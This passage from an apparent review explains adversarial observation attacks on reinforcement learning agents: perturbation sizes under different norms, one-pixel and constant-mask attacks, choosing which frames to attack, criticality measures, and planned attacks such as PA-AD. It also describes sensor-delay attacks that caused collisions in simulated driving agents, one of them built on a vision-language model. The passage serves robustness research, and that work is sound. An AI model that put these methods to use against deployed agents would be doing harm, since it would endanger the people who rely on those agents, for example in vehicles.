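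Hussenot and colleagues perturbed only the newest frame. Huang and colleagues had perturbed the agent's whole input, a stack of the last four frames, which makes the size of the attack hard to state. The frame from step 10 is part of the agent's input at steps 10, 11, 12 and 13, so an attacker who perturbs the whole stack at every step changes that frame four times. If the changes accumulate in the agent's memory, a pixel can change by as much as 4ε. If the attacker instead starts from the clean frame each time, no pixel changes by more than ε, but the agent receives up to four different versions of the frame. In both cases, the attacker has to overwrite frames that the agent has already stored, which someone who can only tamper with the camera or the screen can't do.

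Computing a new perturbation for every frame also takes time during play. Hussenot and colleagues therefore tried a constant mask, a single perturbation that the attacker computes in advance from a recorded game and adds to every frame. Under the ℓ2 limit, a mask with ε = 1 reduced Rainbow to the level of random play in Space Invaders. Reducing DQN to that level took an ε of about 2, according to *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, the workshop paper on the same work. Under the ℓ∞ limit, constant masks were ineffective at every size up to 3.

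The difference between the norms probably has to do with how each mask distributes its changes. At ε = 1, the ℓ∞ mask moves every pixel by one grey level, in the direction of the sign of its average gradient over the recorded game. A pixel whose gradients almost cancel out therefore changes as much as one whose gradients always point the same way. The ℓ2 mask is proportional to the average gradient, so it can concentrate on the pixels that consistently matter. Its limit of 84 grey levels is enough to change 49 pixels by 12 levels each.

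Constant ℓ∞ masks can still work. One of Tekgul and colleagues' attacks, which adds the same perturbation to every frame, was effective from ε = 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels. They built the mask by going through a recorded game and repeatedly adding the smallest change that would flip the agent's action, until the mask flipped 95% of the recorded actions or the search reached its limit. They tested different games and agents, so their result does not contradict the earlier one for Space Invaders. But it does show that a flat curve for one attack is not enough to conclude that perturbations of a given size are harmless under that norm.

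### A few pixels or a few frames

An attacker can also keep a perturbation small by changing only a few pixels. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) let an attacker change between one and ten pixels per frame, each to any value from 0 to 255. The attacker could not see inside the network, so it tried up to 400 inputs per frame and chose the pixels and their values with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the most successful candidates. They attacked agents trained with four algorithms in six Atari games and ran each test 30 times.

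In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, changing one pixel cut the scores of all four agents by more than half. Changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score in Qbert from 10,000 to 0. Changing four or fewer pixels almost completely defeated the agents in most of the games. In Space Invaders, the agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored higher than the DQN agent without an attack, but its score fell faster as the number of changed pixels grew.

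Whether a one-pixel attack is smaller than FGSM depends on the norm. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1 in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. FGSM with ε = 0.001 changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame, which gives an ℓ1 norm of about 7, an ℓ2 norm of 0.084 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.001. The one-pixel change is therefore about seven times smaller in the ℓ1 norm, but about 12 times larger in the ℓ2 norm and 1,000 times larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

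Qu and colleagues also limited the number of frames they attacked, choosing only those in which the agent strongly preferred one action, on the assumption that its choice matters most there. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of an average episode, reduced a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. A missed ball costs a life, so a few well-placed errors can end the game early, and episodes did become shorter as they attacked more frames.

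Qu and colleagues' method pushes the agent towards any action other than its preferred one. They justify this by arguing that any changed action makes the rest of the episode suboptimal. That is true only if the replacement is worse than the original, and some replacements, such as duplicate actions, are not. They also say that attacks on Pong frames have little impact when the ball is far from the paddle.

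### The same question for newer agents

In 2026, several groups attacked agents from the Dreamer family, which learn to predict how their environment will develop and carry an internal state from frame to frame. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for strong attacks on DreamerV3 in 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, in which the agent moves a body such as a robot arm by choosing continuous forces. For each game or task, the search varied the type of attack, the amount of computation it used and ε, which was mostly between 2 and 20 grey levels in the ℓ∞ norm. It scored each attack mainly by how much return the agent lost, with a bonus for changed actions and penalties for long running times and erratic results.

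They reported the share of changed actions alongside the lost return. The table shows six of the best attacks their search found, all with a nominal ε of 10 grey levels, or about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale. The relative loss is the drop in return divided by the absolute value of the unattacked return plus one. A continuous action counts as changed if it shifts by more than a small threshold.

| Game or task | Actions changed | Relative loss of return |
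|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32% | 1.97 |
| Seaquest | 65% | 0.28 |
| Acrobot (swing a two-part pendulum upright) | 33% | 0.99 |
| Hopper (keep a one-legged robot standing) | 83% | 0.99 |
| Reacher (move an arm to an easy target) | 94% | 0.14 |
| Walker (keep a two-legged robot standing) | 92% | 0.15 |

Pong scores can be negative, so the loss there can be about twice the original score, as in a fall from 19.6 to −21. In the other five rows, the return can't fall below zero, so the relative loss can't exceed 1. The agent in Acrobot lost nearly all its return when the attack changed a third of its actions, while the agent in Reacher kept 86% of its return with almost every action changed. A larger ε did not go with a larger loss across games either. The best attack on Qbert used 8 grey levels and caused a relative loss of 0.97, while the best on Alien used 20 and caused a loss of 0.67. These comparisons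 are between different games, and most of the attacks adjusted their strength to the agent's confidence in each frame, so they don't show the effect of raising ε within a single game.

The effort put into the search also mattered. Random sampling from the same set of attacks gave an average relative loss of 0.45 on the Atari games, compared with 1.03 for Guo and colleagues' method. Private Eye, with a relative loss of 7.1, inflates the second average. Without that game, the averages are 0.41 and 0.79, so the better search still caused nearly twice the loss with the same range of ε.

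In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited their attacks on DreamerV3 to 24 grey levels, explaining that a much smaller limit "barely degrades the agent". At that size, their strongest attack lowered the Pong score from 21 to 3, and five earlier methods left it between 7 and 19. Guo and colleagues had caused a near-total loss in Pong with 10 grey levels. The two groups attacked separately trained agents, and Wang and colleagues started their attack only at step 200 of an episode of at most 1,000 steps, so we can't tell from these results which group's method is stronger. But the near-total loss at 10 grey levels does contradict any general rule that DreamerV3 is safe from small perturbations in Pong.

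### A threshold for one attack on one agent

A curve of return against ε can show the perturbation size at which a particular agent begins to fail under a particular attack. Tekgul and colleagues recorded such thresholds for DQN agents with and without defences. The robustly trained agents in the table below come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained them to keep their actions stable under perturbation. Visual Foresight is a defence that predicts the current frame from earlier ones. If the actual frame seems to have been altered, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead. The attacker computes the fixed perturbation in advance and adds it throughout the game.

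| Agent | Attack | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no defence | FGSM | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.9 | −20.5 |
| Pong, robustly trained | FGSM | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, robustly trained | FGSM | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 21.1 |
| Pong, Visual Foresight | Fixed perturbation | 21.0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Freeway, Visual Foresight | Fixed perturbation | 32.0 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

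The robustly trained Pong agent won every point at ε = 0.01 but lost most of them at 0.02, so a test that stopped at 0.01 would have shown no loss. The Freeway agent had the same kind of training, but its score fell gradually and was still about two thirds of its original value at 0.05. A threshold measured in one game is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another.

With Visual Foresight, the scores under the fixed perturbation were higher at 0.05 than at 0.01 in both games. A larger perturbation may be easier for this defence to detect. The result is consistent with the rule that the strongest attack never becomes weaker as ε grows, because the scores come from a fixed procedure that generates a different perturbation at each size, and that perturbation need not be the strongest.

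Any such curve gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do to that agent, apart from random variation between episodes. If FGSM halves the score at some ε, an attacker with the same limit can at least halve it, and a better attack might remove the rest. If FGSM doesn't lower the score, a better attack still might. The loss at ε = 0.01 depends on the game, the agent, the norm, the method of attack and whether the attacker can change stored frames, so there is no general figure for it.

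Some benchmarks condense the curve into a single number. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated highway, measures the return at five perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and reports the area under the curve relative to the unattacked return. A value of 1 means no average loss over the range, and a value above 1 means the return improved. *ARB4WM* uses a similar measure for Dreamer-type agents. Averaging over sizes makes agents easier to compare, but the average doesn't show the threshold at which the return drops. An agent that keeps its full return up to half the maximum ε and then loses all of it gets about 0.5, and so does an agent that loses half its return at the smallest perturbation and no more at larger ones.

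These experiments also show that small perturbations are not always safe. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase Huang and colleagues' ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.001, but not Tekgul and colleagues' perturbations of 0.01. The latter change each pixel by at most two or three levels out of 255, yet with perturbations of that size, FGSM made an undefended Pong agent that had won every point lose every point.

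## Experiments that vary the timing of the perturbation

Most of the attacks described so far perturbed every frame. If flipping the agent's action lowers return only in some states, an attacker should be able to keep ε fixed, leave most frames unperturbed and still lower return nearly as much. Several groups have tested this by varying which steps they attack.

### Attacking where the agent has a strong preference

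Lin and colleagues first wrote the attacker's choice of timing as an optimisation problem. For each step t of an episode of L steps, the attacker picks a perturbation $\delta_t$ and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if the attacker uses the perturbation and 0 if not. The aim is to minimise the agent's expected return with at most Γ attacks:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma$$

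There are too many possible schedules to check them all, so they used a simple rule instead. At each step they measured how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

They attacked only if c(s) reached a threshold β, reasoning that an agent with no clear preference has probably learned that its actions are about equally good. For DQN agents, they first converted the action values into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. In their Pong example, c(s) was below the threshold at step 25, where the perturbation was harmless, and above it at step 84, where the agent missed the ball.

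Lin and colleagues used a targeted attack at the chosen steps to push the agent towards its least preferred action. They kept each perturbation to about 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, or less than two grey levels. They attacked DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, and varied β to change the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

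About three quarters of the perturbations were therefore unnecessary. But the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of steps contributed, because it compared the attack with one on every step rather than one on a random quarter of them. In the invented game of Pong, random flips at 25% of steps lower the score only from 21 to 16.7. In the invented game that ends at the first flip, flips at a random quarter of steps would be more than enough to end it.

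### The same number of perturbations in different places

Kos and Song attacked their A3C agent in Pong using FGSM with ε = 0.001 and compared two schedules with nearly the same number of perturbations. When they perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, the attack had little effect. When they perturbed only frames where the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, about 120 times per episode, the attack was much more effective. They chose this rule to disrupt the agent when it was close to winning a point.

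A state can have a high value without being critical. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is about to score whatever it does, so the value is high but its choice of action doesn't matter. The value rule probably perturbed some of these frames needlessly, and a rule based on differences between actions might have needed fewer perturbations.

Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This took a tenth of the computation and worked as well as computing a new perturbation for every frame, presumably because successive frames of Pong look much alike.

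The damage also depends on how long each perturbation stays in place. Both ten-frame schedules computed perturbations equally often and with the same ε. The schedule that kept each perturbation in place until the next one did as much damage as the full attack. The other did little damage, because the nine clean frames after each perturbation gave the agent time to move its paddle back.

In the hypothetical Pong game, an attacker who flips every tenth action makes 126 flips per episode, but never more than one in the last five steps of a point, so the agent still wins 21–0. If the attacker instead flips the last six actions of every point, also 126 flips, the agent loses every point.

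Persistence may also explain part of the value rule's success. The value estimate usually changes gradually, so frames above the threshold probably come in runs. The perturbations would then have been closer together as well as better timed, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Comparing the rule with perturbations applied in runs of the same length at random moments would separate them.

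### Timing tests on newer agents

*ARB4WM* reports timing tests on four Dreamer-type agents in four simulated control tasks, with ε up to 0.12 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table below averages the results over the four agents for random noise and for an attack designed to make the agent's reading of the current frame conflict with its prediction from earlier frames. Each figure is the area under the curve of return against ε, scaled so that 1 means the maximum score at every ε. The agents score below the maximum even without an attack, so a figure slightly below 1 does not necessarily mean that the perturbation lowered the return.

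| Frames attacked | Designed attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| First half of the episode | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| Every second frame | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.804 | 0.931 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.954 | 0.959 |

Three of the schedules attack half the frames, and the designed attack did the most damage when it came early. *ARB4WM* attributes this to the agent's memory, which carries early errors into later decisions, but the test does not distinguish this cause from other possible ones. An attack in the second half can't reduce rewards the agent has already earned, and a robot that falls over early has to get up again whether or not its memory is intact.

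When applied at every fourth frame, the designed attack did little more harm than random noise. In their work on DreamerV3, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's internal state combines information from many frames and smooths out isolated pixel noise. Memory can therefore protect an agent from a brief perturbation, but it can also prolong the effects of a sustained one.

Experiments with evenly spaced attacks do not measure what an attacker could achieve by choosing when to attack. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses when to attack simulated driving agents. It could attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps, each time replacing one sensor's current reading with the reading from ten steps earlier. This perturbation has no fixed size in any norm, because the old reading differs more from the current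 one when the scene is changing quickly.

Xiong and Chang measured collisions instead of return. Against an agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the learned attacker caused collisions in 35.6% of episodes with about 24 delays per episode, compared with 4.0% for about 30 delays at random times to a randomly chosen sensor. The learned attacker also chose which sensor to delay, so timing was not the only difference. They also tested a driving agent built around a vision-language model, where the attacker could delay only the camera images and so chose only the timing. It caused collisions in 62% of episodes with about 27 delays, compared with at most 2% for about 30 random delays.

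### Measuring how critical a state is

A timing rule needs a measure of how much the choice of action matters. Researchers have proposed several, often for purposes other than attacks. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They gave two definitions. Under the one based on the policy, a state is critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold:

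$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Under the value-based definition, a state is critical if the best action value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy trained to keep its entropy high can exploit quirks of the environment to do so.

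*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* defines criticality, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much the expected return varies across the available actions. For Pong, it suggests a criticality of zero whenever the ball is moving away from the agent, and a rising value as the ball approaches.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the uncertainty about the return. Before the agent acts in state s, the return R has some variance, and once the action is known, the variance is usually smaller. They define the importance of the state as the average reduction:

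$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s) - \mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s,a)\right] = \mathrm{Var}_a\left(Q^\pi(s,a)\right)$$

The second equality holds because the total variance is the variance between actions plus the average variance within each action. The measure is therefore the variance of the action values, which Karino and colleagues calculate as if every action were equally likely. They treat the 10% of states where this variance is highest as critical. In Breakout, these included frames in which the agent had to move towards the falling ball, but not a later frame in which the paddle was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did. The critical moment can come some time before the contact that earns or saves the reward.

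These measures can rank states differently. The table shows them for three invented states with six actions each, under the assumption that the action values are exact. The last column gives the average loss if an attack replaces the best action with one of the other five at random.

| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance | Loss from a random flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
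| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The best measure of how much the choice of action matters at a given moment depends on the attack. The difference in value between the best and worst actions is the loss from an attack that can force the worst action. The difference between the best action's value and the average is proportional to the expected loss from an attack that switches the agent to a random other action. Variance matches neither loss, since it is the same whether one of six actions is bad or five are. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) object to variance measures for this reason in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*.

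*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a related problem. On an empty road, the variance is low because most actions are harmless, even though a sharp turn can send the car into a wall. As one refinement, the paper proposes weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. This could make the measure worse at predicting attacks. A competent driver almost never makes the sharp turn, so the weighted variance would be close to zero, yet an attacker might be able to cause that turn.

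Lin and colleagues' c can also be low in such states, because it compares probabilities instead of values. If an agent gives equal probability to five good actions, none can have more than 0.2, so c is at most 0.2 even if the sixth action would lose a point. The action gap, which compares only the two best actions, would be zero.

### How well the measures predict lost return

Grushin and colleagues checked a measure of this kind against the return that agents lost. They defined the true criticality of step t as the expected drop in discounted return if the agent takes n consecutive random actions from that step and then follows its usual policy. To estimate it, they saved a game at step t, replayed it at least ten times with different random actions, and compared the rewards with those of the original game. They did this for 1,000 episodes per agent, in Pong and in Beamrider, a shooting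 game. They then compared the estimates with variants of Lin and colleagues' c that use either the difference between the highest and lowest action values or the logarithms of the probabilities.

They describe the relationship as "noisy, weak". In Beamrider, many moments with the highest scores on the measure had a true criticality of about zero, even when the agent took four random actions in a row. In Pong, one agent's measure understated the importance of some situations. The measure was still informative. Just before an agent died in Beamrider, the measure was in its top 5% of values in 22% of cases for one agent and 47% for another, compared with about 5% expected if it were unrelated to danger.

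Grushin and colleagues point out that attacking only the highest-ranked steps shows whether those steps matter, but not whether the measure ranked other equally important steps too low.

The number of consecutive random actions also changed the result. In Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect unless the measure was high, but 16 in a row noticeably lowered the return even where the measure was low. In Pong, one agent sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had stopped, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. A measure computed for one action at a time can't capture these effects.

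*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on teams of agents that begins at a chosen step and continues for several more. For each of the next 20 steps, a neural network predicts the total fall in action value over an attack starting at that step. The attacker is most likely to start where the predicted fall is largest.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, trained a detector to find the frames of a Pong video that best predict the return. They then altered the agent's actions in the 30 highest-ranked frames of about 200 in each episode. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points with a detector trained on videos of that agent alone, and by 86 points with one trained on videos of several agents.

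The advantage over random timing was sometimes small and could disappear. Altering the actions in 30 random frames lowered the win rates of other Pong agents by 50 to 63 points. On those agents, the detector trained on a single agent did worse than random selection, lowering win rates by 31 to 40 points, while the detector trained on several agents lowered them by 77 to 85. Different agents visit different states, so a detector can fail on agents it was not trained on. The damage from random timing also shows that attacking only some frames can hurt Pong agents more than Kos and Song's every-tenth-frame attack might suggest.

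Grushin and colleagues changed the agent's actions directly, as did Liu and colleagues. Their results show how changing actions affects the return, but not whether a perturbation of a given ε could cause those changes. States in which the agent strongly prefers one action may also require a larger perturbation to change that action.

### Confident policies, wrong values and busy games

An agent can be confident in its action even when the choice matters little. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues warn that training for return alone can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. For such an agent, c is close to 1 on every frame and can't be used to choose which frames to perturb. They avoided this by adding a reward for entropy during training, which encourages the agent to act randomly where its choice has little effect.

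For DQN agents, c also depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions whose values differ by 0.1, Lin and colleagues' conversion gives a c of 0.05. Multiplying the game's rewards by 10 would raise the difference to 1 and c to 0.46, and multiplying them by 100 would raise c above 0.99. Because this scaling changes c without changing the relative importance of the decisions, an attacker has to choose β separately for each agent.

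Measures based on action values avoid the problem with confidence, but a neural network estimates the values and can get them wrong. Grushin and colleagues note that the action an agent ranks lowest may not be bad, in which case forcing the agent to take it would do little harm. The estimates may be least reliable in unfamiliar states, and a successful attack can take the agent into such states.

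Pong may also have more harmless moments than most games, because the agent's actions don't matter for much of the time that the ball is moving away. In a game with many enemies, a threat can come at almost any time. Two of the five games that Lin and colleagues tested, Seaquest and Chopper Command, have several randomly moving enemies, but their result is an average over all five, so an attacker could need far more than 25% of the steps in some of them. They did not test Space Invaders. The closest comparison is Grushin and colleagues' results for Beamrider, which suggest that an agent in a shooting game can also withstand most isolated flips, though not a long run of them.

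## Experiments that compare attacks of equal size

In the timing experiments, ε stayed fixed and the attacker chose which frames to perturb. In other experiments, researchers perturbed every frame and varied the attacker's objective, again with ε fixed. All the attacks in these experiments can use the same set of perturbations, so any difference in lost return must come from how the attacker chooses among them.

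### Myopic and planned attacks

Sun and colleagues made this comparison on DQN and A2C agents in Atari games, with limits in the ℓ∞ norm. Besides random noise, they used three attacks that treat each step separately:

- MinBest, the objective that Huang and colleagues used, minimises the probability of the agent's preferred action.
- MaxDiff, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, makes the action probabilities as different as possible from the unattacked ones.
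- MinQ minimises the expected action value of the agent's choice, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $\hat s$ is the perturbed observation and Q is the agent's own estimate. Against a DQN agent, this is a targeted attack towards the action with the lowest estimate.

All three attacks are myopic, including MinQ. An action value includes rewards far in the future, but these are the rewards the agent would collect if the attack stopped after the current step.

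An attacker that plans ahead has to account for its own later perturbations. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a later method, SA-RL, trains a network to solve it directly. At every step, the network has to output a complete perturbed observation, which for an Atari screen is thousands of numbers.

Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), has two parts. The director chooses which way to push the agent's behaviour. This is a target action if the agent always takes its top action, or a direction in which to shift the action probabilities if the agent is stochastic. The actor then computes the perturbation within ε that pushes the agent furthest that way, much as in a targeted attack on an image classifier.

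Only the director has to learn about the game. It learns by trial and error and is rewarded for lowering the agent's return. In a game with 18 actions, it chooses from 18 targets instead of from all the ways to alter a picture. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says this division makes the approach workable for observations as large as those in Atari.

Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director would produce the strongest attack at any ε. But training may not find that director, and against stochastic agents the actor solves only an approximate version of its problem.

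### Different scores at the same ε

The table shows some of their results for DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Attack | Pong, ε = 0.0002 | Boxing, ε = 0.001 | Freeway, ε = 0.0003 | RoadRunner, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 96 | 34 | 46,278 |
| Random noise | 21 | 95 | 34 | 44,725 |
| SA-RL | 20 | 94 | 34 | 43,615 |
| MaxDiff | 15 | 95 | 22 | 36,074 |
| MinQ | 14 | 88 | 15 | 5,765 |
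| MinBest | −10 | 53 | 12 | 17,012 |
| PA-AD | −21 | 19 | 9 | 0 |

In Pong, the agent's results at a single ε range from winning every point to losing every point. The perturbations are only about a twentieth of one grey level, so rounding would remove them. The result therefore shows how sensitive the network is, but does not show that someone could defeat this agent by tampering with an ordinary screen.

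The relative strength of the myopic attacks varies. MinBest did far more damage than MinQ in Pong, but less in RoadRunner. Against an A2C agent in Seaquest, MaxDiff cut the score from 1,752 to 46, while MinBest cut it to 356.

SA-RL did barely more damage than noise in these games, although it was trained directly to reduce the return, for as many steps as PA-AD. It did much better against simulated robots, whose observations consist of 11 to 111 numbers. For a four-legged robot called Ant, at ε = 0.15, the return fell from 5,687 to 1,759 under MaxDiff, −872 under SA-RL and −2,580 under PA-AD. For another robot, HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. An attacker therefore needs both the right objective and a search method that works for observations of the size involved.

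Attacks with the same ε can require different amounts of computation. PA-AD's director trained on 5 million frames of play against each DQN agent, while the myopic attacks needed no such training. But PA-AD computed each perturbation in a single FGSM step, whereas MaxDiff and MinQ took ten, so its advantage over those two probably came from choosing better directions rather than from computing perturbations more precisely.

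Planning did not always help much. PA-AD reduced the DQN agent's score in Seaquest from 10,650 to 2,304, but a refined version of MinBest reduced it to 2,337. An A2C agent in Pong scored −13 under PA-AD and −11 under the refined MinBest, with standard deviations of 6 and 7 points.

### Large changes to the policy that lose little

MaxDiff changes the action probabilities as much as it can, yet the Pong agent still scored 15. One possible reason is that a DQN agent takes the action with the highest value. For MaxDiff, Sun and colleagues converted the action values into probabilities, which can change a great deal without changing which action ranks highest. Suppose the probabilities of three actions are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One perturbation changes them to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25. MaxDiff selects the first because it changes the probabilities much more, but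 only the second causes an action flip.

MinQ may instead have failed in Pong because its perturbations were too small to force the action it targeted. Forcing a particular action usually takes a larger perturbation than forcing any change, and an attempt that falls short can leave the original action in place. Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a Pong DQN agent at ε = 0.005, which is 25 times larger, and forced a randomly chosen action every time. The same attack on an image classifier with a similar network succeeded only 15% of the time. They explain that a classifier's training widens the margin between the correct label and the others, while a DQN's training makes the value estimates accurate without widening the gaps between them.

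Even attacks that change an agent's actions can leave its return intact. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) counted these changes in a simple navigation task. The agent moves half a unit at a time across a square, losing a point for each step, gaining 10 for reaching the gold and losing 10 for hitting a bomb. At ε = 0.25, the attacker can shift each coordinate the agent observes by up to half a step.

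| Attack at ε = 0.25 | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 |
| Random noise | 4.34 |
| Lower the estimated value of the preferred action | 4.06 |
| Search for the observation that leads to the lowest-valued action | −20.75 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −18.12 |

The attack on the preferred action flipped the agent's choice in 28% of the states it visited but barely lowered its return. Most of the flips probably swapped one move for another that was about equally good, such as going right and then up instead of up and then right. A typical successful run takes only about six penalized steps, so if each flip had wasted even one step, the return would have fallen by more than a point. Venkatesh and colleagues instead attribute the attack's weakness to its flip rate.

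The search attack tried 32 candidate observations at each step and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest estimated value. It did not plan ahead, yet it did about as much damage as the trained attacker, so using action values was enough to ruin the agent in this task.

### When the preferred action leads to the trap

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world to show how a myopic attack can protect the agent from the worst outcome. The agent starts in the left part of the grid. The right part contains a goal with a reward of +1 and a trap with a reward of −1, and reaching either ends the episode. All other squares give zero reward. The agent can cross to the right part only by moving right from one square, the gateway.

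Without an attack, the agent goes to the gateway, moves right and reaches the goal, for a return of +1. An attacker who always pushes it off its preferred action makes it move down at the gateway instead, so it never crosses and its return is 0. The strongest attacker leaves the agent alone at the gateway, because the paths to the trap and the goal begin with the same move. It then diverts the agent on the right-hand side, for a return of −1. This attacker lowers the return by 2, while the one that always changes the agent's action lowers it by 1.

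MinQ makes the same mistake. Under the original policy, moving right from the gateway has an action value of +1 and moving down has a value of 0, so MinQ pushes the agent down. These values assume that the attack stops once the agent has crossed the gateway, but if the attack continues, moving right has a value of −1.

The performance difference lemma gives the same totals. Moving down at the gateway has an advantage of −1, and the agent loses nothing afterwards. Moving right has an advantage of zero. If the agent can still turn back after each diversion, the whole loss of 2 comes from the final step into the trap.

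An attacker who can choose when to attack could avoid the mistake by skipping the gateway. Qiaoben and colleagues use a second grid to show that timing alone is not always enough. Suppose the agent would go right at a crossing, and an untargeted attack always makes it go down instead. The attacker can then choose only between right and down, and cannot steer the agent toward a trap in a third direction. A targeted attack can do so if ε is large enough.

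Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic agents, using a game with two decisions. In an example with invented numbers, the agent continues from the first state to the second with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops with 8 points. In the second state, it wins 10 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets nothing, so continuing is worth 9 points on average. The expected return is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6.

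Now suppose an attacker can shift the probabilities by 0.3 in each state. MinBest lowers the chance of continuing to 0.3 and the chance of winning the 10 points to 0.6, which makes the second state worth 6:

$$0.3\times 6+0.7\times 8=7.4$$

A planned attack makes the same change in the second state but raises the chance of continuing to 0.9:

$$0.9\times 6+0.1\times 8=6.2$$

Both attacks change the action probabilities by the same amount in both states, but the planned attack lowers the agent's return by 2.4 points and MinBest lowers it by only 1.2. In the first state, the planned attack makes the agent more likely to take its preferred action. An objective that counts changed actions or measures how much the policy has changed is therefore a poor substitute for lost return.

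### Space Invaders and Pong at larger sizes

Qiaoben and colleagues built an attack that plans differently from PA-AD. They first trained a second agent to get the lowest possible score in the game, then perturbed each observation so that the attacked agent imitated the second agent. Training the second agent took 1 million steps, compared with 40 million for the A2C agents it was used against.

They describe MinQ as pessimistic from the attacker's point of view, because it assumes that the attacked agent will keep playing about as well as before. Their own attack optimistically assumes that the agent will play almost as badly as possible. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends partly on ε. If the attacker can rarely force the action it wants, the agent will not reach the worst positions that the bad player reaches, and the plan may not help much.

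The table shows their results for A2C agents. They computed each perturbation either in one FGSM step or in ten smaller steps.

| Attack | Space Invaders, one step | Space Invaders, ten steps | Pong, one step | Pong, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinQ | 150 | 148 | −21 | −21 |
| MinBest | 109 | 140 | −21 | −21 |
| MaxDiff | 183 | 133 | −21 | −20.8 |
| Imitate the bad player | 80 | 27 | −21 | −21 |

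In Space Invaders, where ε was 0.014, the agent scored 634 without an attack and 459 under random noise. In Pong, where ε was 0.008, it scored 21 in both cases. Qiaoben and colleagues measured ε in the ℓ2 norm, apparently scaled by the square root of the number of inputs, so 0.014 would be a typical change of three or four grey levels per pixel. Each score is an average over only five episodes, and the standard deviations in Space Invaders range from about 25 to 150 points, so the smaller differences between attacks may be due to chance.

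The Pong attacks look equally strong because the score cannot fall below −21, but they may differ in strength at a smaller ε. When ε is very small, the attacker can change only some of the agent's decisions, and the score depends on which ones it changes. As ε grows, even a crude attack changes enough actions to make the agent lose every point, so a better attack can't lower the score further. In Sun and colleagues' tests at much smaller sizes, the Pong agents' scores were still far apart. Tekgul and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since all five of their attacks completely defeated their undefended Pong agents at ε = 0.01.

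It is harder to reduce the score to its minimum in Space Invaders than in Pong. Disrupting the agent's play is enough in Pong, because a paddle that moves at random loses nearly every point, but a laser cannon that moves and fires at random still hits some invaders. To bring the Space Invaders score close to zero, an attacker has to stop the agent from hitting anything, and a deliberately bad player has learned how to avoid hitting invaders.

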